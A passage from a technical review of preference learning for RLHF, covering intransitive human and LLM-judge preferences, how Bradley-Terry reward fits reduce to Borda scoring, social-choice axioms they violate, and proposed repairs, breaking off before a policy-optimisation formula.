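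In the second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky screened 36 students, kept 15, and adjusted the applicants' scores to suit each student's apparent threshold. When each pair was decided by the majority of three choices, 30.7% of triples were cyclic. Under the best-fitting transitive probabilities, noise alone would have produced 19.9%, so the excess was about 11 percentage points. None of the students realised that their choices were intransitive, and a few denied it.

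#### Cycles without ignoring anything

Tversky also showed that cycles can arise when a judge uses all the information. Suppose the judge compares two options one dimension at a time and prefers x to y when

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big) > 0.$$

Here u_i(x) is the value of x on dimension i, and φ_i turns a difference on that dimension into an advantage or disadvantage. Tversky proved that, with three or more dimensions, this rule is always transitive only if every φ_i is linear. The rule then amounts to giving each option a total score.

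Take three answers whose scores all add up to 3:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If an advantage counts as the square root of the difference in points, a gap twice as large counts only 1.41 times as much. A is 1 point better than B on both accuracy and clarity, which counts for 2 in total, and 2 points worse on completeness, which counts for 1.41, so A beats B. B beats C and C beats A in the same way.

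Tversky thought that people are more likely to form an overall score when they see options one at a time, and to compare dimension by dimension when the display lines up the dimensions. If he was right, putting two responses side by side could itself make cycles more likely.

### Changing one's mind is not a cycle

Tversky's test used the standard chi-squared distribution, which is wrong when the best-fitting probabilities sit on the boundary of what the hypothesis allows, in this case at exactly 50%. Iverson and Falmagne redid the tests in 1985 with the correct distribution, and only one of the violations remained significant. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober found that few later authors had noticed the correction, counting over 600 citations of Tversky in the previous 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne.

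They also had a deeper objection, that a person's choices can form a cycle when added together even if she has a consistent ranking each time she chooses. A student's adviser might pick the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time, because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but it changes from day to day, so her choices over the week form a majority cycle, as the votes of three people with different rankings can.

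A violation of weak stochastic transitivity therefore doesn't show that a person ever held circular preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues instead tested the triangle inequality, which any mixture of strict rankings must satisfy. Only one of Tversky's eight participants violated it significantly, though a second had a p-value that rounds to 0.05. Tversky had picked these eight out of 18 because they seemed prone to cycles, so one violation is weak evidence of circular preferences.

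They then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. Each student compared every pair 20 times in three sets of gambles: Tversky's own with updated prizes, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two violated the triangle inequality significantly, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% level. But both came from the same student, who may have been a real exception. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations picked at random, though it could miss small ones. Among 107 older data sets that pooled many people's choices, four showed significant violations.

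The experiment also measured how often people's choices form cycles, which is rarely done. Cycles made up about 11% of triples in each of the two cash sets and 3% in the set with other prizes, averaging the counts that Regenwetter and colleagues list for each student. These rates are well within the range that noise can produce. The counts are also a poor guide to who is intransitive. The one student who failed the test had cyclic rates of 14.5% and 23% in the two cash sets, while another reached 27.5% and passed comfortably.

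#### Can choice shares settle the question?

Birnbaum (2011) pointed out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that a person's choices can satisfy the triangle inequality even if the person is intransitive every time. Suppose someone makes all three comparisons in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they choose the opposite cycle. A then beats B in 66% of rounds, B beats C in 66% and C beats A in 66%. The adviser's choice shares are almost identical, though her preferences are never circular. To tell the two people apart, we would need to know which choices each made together in a round, and Tversky's round-by-round records have not survived.

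Analysing the rounds requires an assumption about when preferences change. Regenwetter and colleagues assumed that choices are independent, as if the person drew a new ranking before each one. A person who holds the adviser's three rankings equally often would then produce the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in 8/27 (29.6%) of rounds, even though each ranking is transitive. Birnbaum preferred to assume that a person has one set of true preferences throughout a round and makes independent errors. Researchers can then estimate the error rate e by showing each pair twice in a round, because the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If errors are rare and the same cycle keeps recurring, the person's true preferences are probably intransitive.

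The two sides never agreed about independence. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, objected that Birnbaum's later tests of it had unknown false-alarm rates and gave results that did not replicate within a participant. They disagreed less about transitivity, since Birnbaum also called the evidence against it "underwhelming". In his experiments on risky choices, Birnbaum (2010) had found that few people's choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder, the rule behind Tversky's prediction.

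More recent work is less favourable to transitivity. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times along with choice frequencies to separate preferences from noise. In two datasets, they concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity reflected nontransitive preferences, which no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could explain. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues (2024) also seek to explain the violations, and ask whether people trade dimensions off against each other or ignore some of them.

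Some people probably have stable circular preferences among options designed to produce them, but such people are hard to find without screening. Nearly all of this evidence concerns gambles with two visible dimensions. Written answers have many more dimensions, which gives Tversky's mechanism more ways to produce circular preferences, but they usually differ in overall quality too, which makes such preferences less likely.

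### Cycles among judges who disagree

A group can have a majority cycle even if every member is consistent, and Liu and colleagues calculated how likely this is. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so the group's opinion can be described by the share of members who hold each ranking. If every possible set of shares is equally likely, the probability of a majority cycle is 1/16, or about 6%. Real opinions aren't spread evenly over these possibilities. For example, if the three responses are short, medium and long, and nobody ranks the medium one last, a majority cycle is impossible.

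Their theorems are about many responses. Suppose m judges, at least three, each rank n responses, and each judge draws a ranking from what Liu and colleagues call a Luce model. The formula is the one for Plackett-Luce rankings, though they distinguish the two in a footnote. If all the strengths lie between two fixed positive limits, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

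where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on m and on the limits. As responses multiply, a cycle becomes practically certain.

The exponential can be derived by dividing the responses into triples that don't overlap. In the alarm-clock picture of Plackett-Luce, the order within a triple depends only on that triple's clocks, so the triples are independent. With three judges and equal strengths, each triple has a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic, so the chance that k of these triples contain no cycle is (17/18)^k. For 100 responses, which contain 33 such triples, this is 15%, so the probability of a cycle somewhere is at least 85%. But the average proportion of triples that are cyclic is 5.6% regardless of the number of responses.

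Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will fail to capture human preferences with high probability. Their assumptions don't support this for the population from which the judges are drawn, because a Bradley-Terry model can represent the population's win probabilities under Plackett-Luce. Cycles occur only in the majority votes of the m sampled judges, where they arise by chance. For three responses with strengths of 3, 2 and 1, a panel of three judges has a majority cycle 3.3% of the time, and a panel of 101 less than once in a thousand. The theorem gets a high probability of a cycle only by keeping the panel fixed while adding responses with strengths between the same two limits, so that more and more of them are nearly tied.

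The result matters if the panel is the whole group whose wishes count, such as a committee of five. Liu and colleagues show that the top of the list is affected too. With three judges, the probability that some response is a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses. But most reward datasets use judges as a sample of a larger population, so what matters is whether that population has a majority cycle. Such a cycle requires structured disagreement, with at least three camps and no majority camp, and how common that is has to be measured from data.

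### Counts in language-model data

Most datasets of human comparisons cannot show a cycle, because each prompt has only two responses. When developers split rankings into pairs, a single judge's labels cannot show a cycle either.

A large dataset with more answers per question does not necessarily help. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to 300,000 questions. At least 95% of the comparisons come from discussion sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, where nobody compared the answers directly. The original dataset counts one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. Because the preferred comment always has the higher score, these labels cannot form a cycle and are transitive by construction.

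The cycle rates that Jahan and colleagues report are for models acting as judges:

| Judge | Cyclic triples | Change in accuracy when the answers swap places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | +0.5 points |
| Llama-4 Scout | 12.2% | −1.7 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | −2.0 points |

All three rates are below the 25% ceiling, so on their own they don't refute Bradley-Terry. But noise is an unlikely explanation for the cycles, because the researchers set the models' sampling temperature to 0, which removes most randomness, and took the majority of three runs. Position bias is more plausible. In Jahan and colleagues' example, the pairs appear in the order A and B, B and C, C and A, so a judge who always picked the first answer would produce a cycle every time. The models whose accuracy suffered most from swapping the answers also had the most cycles. This is consistent with position bias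 causing some of the cycles, but three models are too few to establish that.

It is also unclear which triples Jahan and colleagues counted in the total. They call a triple untestable if B beats both A and C, since the third comparison then cannot complete a cycle, but such a triple is transitive. If they left these triples out, a judge who flipped a coin for each comparison would have an intransitivity rate of 33% instead of 25%, and their rates should be compared with 33%.

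Other cycles in the literature are artificial. To test models that can represent cycles, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built them from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each prompt has four responses rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each cycle uses three responses and three qualities, chosen so that A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another and C beat A on the third. These data can show whether a model can learn a cycle, but not whether any judge's preferences are cyclic.

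### Several orderings inside one judge

The adviser's explanation may apply to language models as well. A model gives different answers to the same question on different runs, and it learned from text by people with incompatible views. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a model's choices come from one ordering with noise or from a mixture of several orderings.

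They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in four tasks. Two were factual: choosing the city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. The other two were choosing the funnier joke and choosing which of two people a runaway car should hit, a task taken from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. The models answered many times, under four wordings and with the items in both orders.

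The first step was to measure how far the win probabilities fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. For three items ranked i, j, k by Borda score (average win probability), the shortfall is

$$\max\big(\max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\; 0\big).$$

Chawla and colleagues averaged this shortfall over all triples and compared it with simulations in which the win probability depends only on the gap in Borda scores. The observed shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly every case. It remained larger when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so position bias can't be the whole explanation. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine.

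This is good evidence against a single score with the same noise on every pair, and so against Bradley-Terry. It doesn't measure how common cycles are, because a profile can fail strong transitivity and still have a clear majority order, as the profile in which A beats C only 55% of the time does.

The second step was to fit a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own rewards θ_k, its own weight π_k and a chance α_k of answering at random:

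$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right].$$

To guard against overfitting, they hid all the comparisons of some pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

According to Okahara and colleagues, other researchers also often explain intransitivity as a mixture of consistent orders, but such mixtures explain only some of it here. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found only one ordering even though the first test had found excess violations, so something else must cause those violations. The clearest case is OLMo 3 on half-lives, with one ordering and an excess of nearly 8 points. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several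 orderings from noise that is correlated across items, and that they have no independent check on the orderings it finds. The triangle inequality would be a stricter test, because no mixture of consistent orders can violate it.

The orderings also don't always look like points of view. Describing OLMo 3's beliefs about city populations took the equivalent of nearly five orderings. Denver, which is actually 19th among US cities, was third in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it would produce the same statistical pattern as a conflict of values.

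They also fitted the mixture to people's answers in the Moral Machine. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, gives priority to children and pregnant women. The next, with 26%, gives priority to doctors, executives and others of high status, and a third has 15%. Many different people gave these answers, so the components most naturally describe groups of people rather than one person's shifting moods. These groups do disagree, but not in a way that tends to produce majority cycles. If 59% of judges shared one strict ranking, the majority's preferences would follow that ranking on every pair. The component is noisier than that, so a cycle among closely matched characters remains possible.

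## What does the fit return when no reward matches the data?

When no reward can match the preferences, training still finishes without a warning and gives every response a score. The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, and the measure of closeness determines which option ranks first when judges disagree.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Suppose a share q of judges prefers one response to another, and the model predicts p. The average loss on that pair splits into two parts:

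$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

H(q) is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). It measures how much the judges disagree, and no choice of reward can change it. The other part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart.

Pukdee and colleagues show in their Theorem 5.2 that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over a whole dataset means minimising the average divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities. Each pair is weighted by how often it was compared, so pairs that nobody compared have no weight. If the profile is BT-embeddable, one set of rewards makes every divergence zero. If it isn't, the best fit leaves errors on some pairs to reduce them on others.

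The divergence is largest for confident mistakes. When judges are evenly split between two options, it is 0.02 if the model predicts that 60% prefer one of them, 0.51 if it predicts 90%, and 1.61 if it predicts 99%. The fit therefore tends to spread its error over several pairs instead of getting one pair badly wrong.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Let n_ij be the number of comparisons between options i and j, q_ij the share that i won, and p_ij = σ(r_i − r_j) the model's prediction. Differentiating the total loss with respect to r_i gives

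$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,(p_{ij} - q_{ij}).$$

At the optimum this is zero for every option, so

$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,p_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,q_{ij}.$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for i, and the right side is the number i had. The fit matches every option's total wins, even when its predicted win rate is wrong for every pair. Because the loss is convex, any rewards that satisfy this equation for every option minimize the loss. If chains of comparisons link all the options, those rewards are unique up to an added constant.

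When judges compare every pair equally often, the n_ij cancel, and an option's total wins depend only on its Borda score, the average of its win probabilities against the others. To see how this fixes the order of the rewards, add up the predicted win probabilities of an imaginary option with reward x against all n options:

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma(x - r_j).$$

At x = r_i, the sum F(x) includes option i against itself, which contributes σ(0) = 1/2, and the other terms add up to i's observed wins. So F(r_i) = 1/2 + (n − 1) × (Borda score of i). Because F rises with x, the option with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

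Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this as the main theorem of *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), and they credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014. The 2023 version adds a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps the fitted rewards finite even if some option never loses. The argument still works because the penalty term also rises with the reward.

The theorem assumes that every option can have its own reward. It gives the order of the rewards but not their spacing, which depends on all the Borda scores together.

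### Red, green and blue

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Borda order and the majority disagree. Two judges rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats both red and green by three judges to two, so it is the Condorcet winner.

Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, because all five judges prefer it to green and two prefer it to blue. Blue wins 6 and green wins 2. The Borda scores are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, so red gets the highest reward. Setting blue's reward to 0 leaves two equations to solve:

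$$\sigma(r_{\text{red}} - r_{\text{green}}) + \sigma(r_{\text{red}}) = 1.4, \qquad \sigma(-r_{\text{red}}) + \sigma(-r_{\text{green}}) = 1.2.$$

The solution is about 0.31 for red and −1.24 for green.

| Pair | Share of judges | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Green over blue | 40% | 22% |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |

All three predictions are too low by the same 18 percentage points. With three options and equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the errors are always equal in size and form a cycle, because each option's errors must cancel. If the fit underestimates how often red beats green, it must overestimate how often red beats blue by the same amount.

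The average loss is 0.56. Of this, 0.45 comes from disagreement between the judges, and 0.11 is the divergence that a perfect model of the win probabilities would remove. The training loss alone doesn't show this split, so with one label per pair, a developer can't tell whether a high loss means the judges disagree or the model is wrong.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues call red a counterintuitive result, since three of the five judges put blue first. But the other two put blue last and nobody puts red last, so someone looking for a compromise might well choose red. The problem is that this result comes from the loss function rather than from a decision by the developer.

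### Changing which pairs judges compare

If the judges hold the same opinions but compare red with blue more often than the other two pairs, the weights in the divergence change, and so do the rewards.

| Red–blue comparisons, relative to each other pair | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.31 | 0 | −1.24 |
| Twice as many | 0 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Ten times as many | −0.31 | 0 | −1.55 |

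Red and blue tie when judges compare them exactly twice as often, and blue comes first when they compare them more often than that. Extra comparisons of red with green instead increase red's lead over blue, to 0.95 with ten times as many and to 1.39 in the limit. At that limit, the model would predict that red beats blue 80% of the time, although three judges in five prefer blue.

None of this can happen if the profile is BT-embeddable. One set of rewards then makes every divergence zero, so changing the weights affects the fitted rewards only through sampling error. A developer can check for this by reweighting the pairs and refitting the model. If the rewards change by more than sampling error would explain, no single set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits the data.

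In RLHF, the compared responses usually come from a language model, so the weights depend on what that model tends to write. Suppose the model draws both responses in each pair independently, producing response j with probability w_j. The number of comparisons between i and j is then proportional to w_i w_j. The factor w_i cancels from the condition for option i, so the Borda argument still holds with weighted averages. The fit therefore orders rewards by the chance of beating a random response from the model, counting a response drawn against itself as half a win. In the colour example, the same preferences put red first if green makes up more than a fifth of the responses, and blue first if green makes up less.

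Cycles show the same dependence. In the Condorcet paradox, where each step has a win probability of 2/3, comparing each pair equally often gives all three options a Borda score of 1/2, so their rewards are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The rewards are also equal if one judge always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the fitted model is the same as for a judge who flips a coin.

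But if each preference in the cycle stays at 2/3 and judges compare A with B twice as often as each other pair, A's reward ends up 0.27 above B's, with C halfway between. Doubling the comparisons of B with C instead gives B the highest reward, so when preferences are cyclic, the winner depends on which pair judges compare most often.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced the Borda result to explain the effect of hidden context, their term for information that influenced the judges but is unavailable to the reward model. In their example, a company trains an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college, using feedback from its customers. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less, which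 benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need it.

Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of +1.2, but only 20% of users prefer it, so its fitted reward is 1.39 lower than the reward for leaving it out. With only two options, Bradley-Terry matches the win probability exactly, but the reward is still lower because a comparison records which option a person prefers and not how much it matters to them.

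Siththaranjan and colleagues prove with a simple case that no method of fitting comparisons can always rank options by their average value. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone. Option B could be worth +3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, for an average of +1, or it could be worth +1 and −3, for an average of −1. Half the judges prefer B in both cases, so the comparisons are identical. Comparisons do give the right order if the variation in value around each option's average is independent and has the same distribution for every option.

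Borda scoring can also put the wrong option first when the majority would choose correctly. In another of their examples, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For B, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60%, and B beats C 90%, so both the majority and the average value rank them A, B, C. The Borda scores are 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.25 for C. B scores highest because it beats C more often than A does. The fitted reward for B is 0.15 higher than for A.

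When a judge has ranked every option, an option's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it. The score stays the same if the judge's favourite goes from slightly better to far better than the rest, but it rises if mediocre options are added below the favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the score therefore underweights strong preferences, and that this may be good or bad. The underweighting hurt the low-income students, but a rule that gave more weight to whoever felt most strongly could also be dangerous.

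They also tested hidden context on a real dataset. Some labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data record which response was more helpful, and others which was less harmful. The researchers relabelled half the data with GPT-3.5 so that the prompt no longer revealed which criterion applied. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to defeat safety training. The model trained on helpfulness did so 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4%, and the one trained on both 25%. The experiment is good evidence that a single reward blends the two criteria. It is weaker evidence about Borda scores in particular, since each prompt had only two responses.

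The result also depends on who supplies the labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors lead to a policy that optimises an implicit aggregation rule instead of society's preferences.

### The incentive to misreport

Under Borda scoring, a judge can sometimes help a favourite by lying only about other options. In the colour example, red wins, but three judges like blue best. If two of those three claim to prefer green to red, red's total drops from 7 wins to 5, while blue keeps its 6. Blue's reward is then 0.27 above red's.

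Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive as a known property of the Borda count but don't report anyone acting on it. To profit from it, a judge would need to know roughly how the others will vote and which responses are close rivals. A contractor who labels a small share of the data and is paid by the hour has little reason to try, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might have more. Switching to another voting rule wouldn't entirely remove the problem, because Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any non-dictatorial rule that picks one winner can be manipulated if three or more options can win.

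### Which voting axioms does the fit break?

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the right standard depends on why judges disagree. If they are making noisy guesses at the same truth, a statistical fit is a sensible way to find it. If they hold different values, there may be no truth to estimate, and the standard should instead be whether the rule for combining their preferences is fair. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, expresses such requirements as axioms.

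| Axiom | Requirement | Free rewards, equal comparisons | Linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | If everyone prefers i to j, i ranks above j | Holds | Can fail |
| Majority consistency | An option that most judges rank first comes first | Can fail | Can fail |
| Condorcet consistency | A Condorcet winner comes first | Can fail | Can fail |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the fit returns it | Can fail | Can fail |
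| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of i and j does not depend on other options | Can fail | Can fail |

In the colour example, the fit breaks four of the five. Red gets the highest reward even though most judges rank blue first, blue is the Condorcet winner, and the ranking blue, red, green agrees with every majority. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would get a higher reward than red.

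Pareto optimality holds in the third column because if every judge ranks i above j, any judge who prefers j to some other option must also prefer i to it. The Borda score of i is therefore higher. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) examined fits with unrestricted rewards. According to Ge and colleagues, the paper shows that Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality but can violate pairwise majority consistency, using examples in which some pairs are compared more often than others. The colour example shows that the violation can also occur when all pairs are compared equally often.

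When a dataset compares only some pairs of responses, the fit can reverse a preference that every judge shares. Suppose four judges rank four responses A, B, C, D, five rank them C, D, A, B, and one ranks them D, C, A, B. All ten prefer A to B. If the dataset compares only A with D, D with C, and C with B, then A beats D 40% of the time, C beats D 90%, and B beats C 40%. These comparisons form a chain, so the fit matches all three rates exactly, with rewards of −0.41 for A, 1.79 for B, 2.20 for C and 0 for D. But it also predicts that B would beat A 90% of the time, an error that can't be detected from the training data.

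#### When rewards are linear

Ge and colleagues study rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, r = θ·x, which is what the last layer of a reward model computes. With this restriction, the fit can violate Pareto optimality even when judges compare every pair equally often. The result holds for any loss that can fall below its value at zero and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing, so replacing the logistic function with another standard choice doesn't rule out the violation.

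The two features in the construction can be called detail and courtesy. Response A has 2 units of detail and 1 of courtesy, B has 1 of each, and C has neither. Two judges value both features equally and rank the responses A, B, C. A third dislikes detail, doesn't care about courtesy, and ranks them C, B, A. The best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are evenly spaced, at 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Detail alone can produce these rewards, so courtesy gets a weight of zero.

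Ge and colleagues then add a response C′ that is 0.01 less detailed than C and 0.02 more courteous. The first two judges prefer it to C for its courtesy, and the third prefers it for having less detail. The fitted reward depends only on detail and increases with it, so it ranks C′ below C. They also add a slightly shifted copy each of A and B, so that each original comparison occurs four times and the best weights hardly change.

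The condition at the optimum explains what goes wrong. For linear rewards it becomes

$$\sum_i x_i \,(\text{predicted wins of } i - \text{observed wins of } i) = 0.$$

The fit no longer has to match the observed wins of each response. For each feature, it only has to match the total over all responses of wins multiplied by the feature's value. C and C′ have nearly the same features, so if the fit predicts too many wins for one and too few for the other by the same amount, the errors nearly cancel in every total.

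Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, simplify this further and show that the fit can misrank options even with one consistent judge if the size of the weights is capped. Suppose the judge gives the features weights of 0.5 and 1. A, at (1, 0), scores 0.5, B, at (0, 0), scores 0, and C, at (−0.1, 0.1), scores 0.05, so the judge prefers C to B. The best-fitting weights of length 1 are about (1.00, 0.06), which put C below B. Fitting A's large lead over B and C uses most of the allowed length, which leaves the second weight too small to rank C above B. Disagreement between judges has a similar effect without an explicit cap, because large reward differences increase the loss when some judges always vote the other way.

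The judges here represent written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than people. Large groups of people seldom agree unanimously, but one response is often better than another on every one of a handful of principles. If the learned reward violates that unanimous ranking, a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can still violate Pareto optimality, including polynomials of any fixed degree and networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, under suitable limits on their weights. For polynomials of degree d, their example needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The theorems don't establish how often large models fail. But for any given set of responses, a flexible enough model can give each its own reward,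 and with equal numbers of comparisons the violation then disappears.

### Repairs

Ge and colleagues first tried replacing the judges' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This restores pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards, but they prove that no linear rule based only on majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their own rule adapts the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat by a majority. It considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From the options that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. This rule satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency and pairwise majority consistency, but it is a procedure for choosing among rankings, so developers can't directly use it as a loss function.

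*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programs, which optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints. Every feasible solution of its first program satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, but it may not rank a Condorcet winner first. The second program starts by deleting enough majority preferences to break every cycle, while keeping every unanimous preference. Its feasible solutions satisfy all the axioms in the table except independence of irrelevant alternatives.

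Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. If the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, then under suitable assumptions a linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality, even for comparisons absent from the training data. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Real responses are far from this uniform, so the result is mainly a reason to try selecting or reweighting comparisons. It also agrees with the budget explanation, since uniform data give every direction equal influence.

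#### Near-duplicate responses

A language model often gives the same answer in slightly different words, and these near-copies shift the Borda scores of everything else. In the colour example, adding a second green that every judge treats like the first raises red's average win probability from 70% to 80% and leaves blue's at 60%. Adding a pale blue instead, which every judge ranks just below blue, raises blue's average to 73% and lowers red's to 60%, so blue comes first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that developers can often find and merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to handle.

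*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard fit isn't robust to near-copies and proposes a weighted loss, which gives less weight to responses in crowded regions and more to a response that represents a large region by itself. In a case study with text written by GPT-4o mini and simulated judges with diverse tastes, adding near-copies significantly changed the standard fit's rewards for responses about art and romance, while the weighted rewards stayed about the same.

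The method requires choosing how to measure the distance between responses and which possible responses to cover. Its guarantee holds only if win probabilities change smoothly as the text changes. That condition can fail when a tiny edit decides the comparison, as the corrected typo did.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues defend ordinary RLHF against these criticisms. They assume that each pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one label, because developers rarely pay several people to label the same pair. Every observed win share is then 0 or 1, so an option's Borda score is the number of rivals it beat divided by a constant, and ranking by Borda is the same as ranking by Copeland. A Condorcet winner comes first because it has beaten every rival. If the labels agree with a single ranking, the fit returns that ranking. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this explains why RLHF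 works well despite breaking so many axioms in general.

When several judges label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose training on a single label, the majority's choice. They prove that, with complete rankings from all the judges, the result satisfies Pareto optimality and the three majority axioms. In the colour example, the majority labels put blue above red and green, and red above green, so the fit ranks blue first. Ge and colleagues' negative result doesn't apply here because Xiao and colleagues let each response have its own reward.

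The proof assumes finite rewards, but a Condorcet winner never loses in these data, so its best-fitting reward is infinite. The small penalty used by Siththaranjan and colleagues keeps the rewards finite, and the options are then ranked as claimed. But the sizes of the rewards now depend on the penalty, or on when training stops. They no longer reflect how much support an option has, because a 51% majority produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

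The assumption that every pair gets a label is also demanding, since nine responses need 36 labels. If judges compare A with C and B with C, and both beat C, the fit gives A and B equal rewards regardless of which one most judges prefer. Xiao and colleagues cite Ouyang and colleagues' contractors as a case where all pairs were covered, but those contractors ranked the responses, so all the labels for a prompt came from one person's ranking. That ranking is easy to recover, but it doesn't show what most judges prefer.

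A more serious problem is that one label is a random draw from the judges. The theorem guarantees that the fit follows the labels, which may not match the majority. Suppose a different randomly chosen judge labels each pair in the colour example:

| Labels | Probability | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blue beats red and green | 36% | Blue |
| Red beats blue | 40% | Red |
| Blue beats red, green beats blue | 24% | Three-way tie |

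Red beats green in every case. The fit puts blue, the judges' Condorcet winner, alone at the top only 36% of the time, less often than red. If one random judge labels all three pairs instead, blue comes first 60% of the time and red 40%.

A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose there are 1,000 similar prompts, each with a red, a green and a blue response and one label per pair. Red wins about 1,400 comparisons, blue 1,200 and green 400. A network that treats these prompts alike gives them all the same rewards, so it fits the totals and again returns 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. The Copeland result applies only if the network fits each prompt's labels separately, which for noisy labels amounts to memorising them. A model that generalises well averages the labels, and so ranks responses by Borda count. One label per pair is therefore a weak explanation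 for the success of RLHF.

Training on real majority votes avoids this, because the averaging happens before the label is recorded, but it requires more labels, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. If 60% of judges prefer blue to red, a vote of three random judges picks blue 65% of the time, five judges 68%, and 25 judges 85%. Clearer preferences need fewer votes. The agreement rate among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors implies a typical win probability of 84%, at which three judges pick the majority's choice 93% of the time. Borda and Copeland are most likely to disagree on close pairs, which also need the most votes.

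## How much does the misfit matter for the trained model?

Errors in the fitted reward affect the policy trained on it. How much they shift the policy's behaviour depends on the penalty for diverging from the reference model and on what that model already tends to write.

### The best policy under the penalty

The usual objective, average reward minus β times the distance from the reference model, has an exact solution for each prompt:

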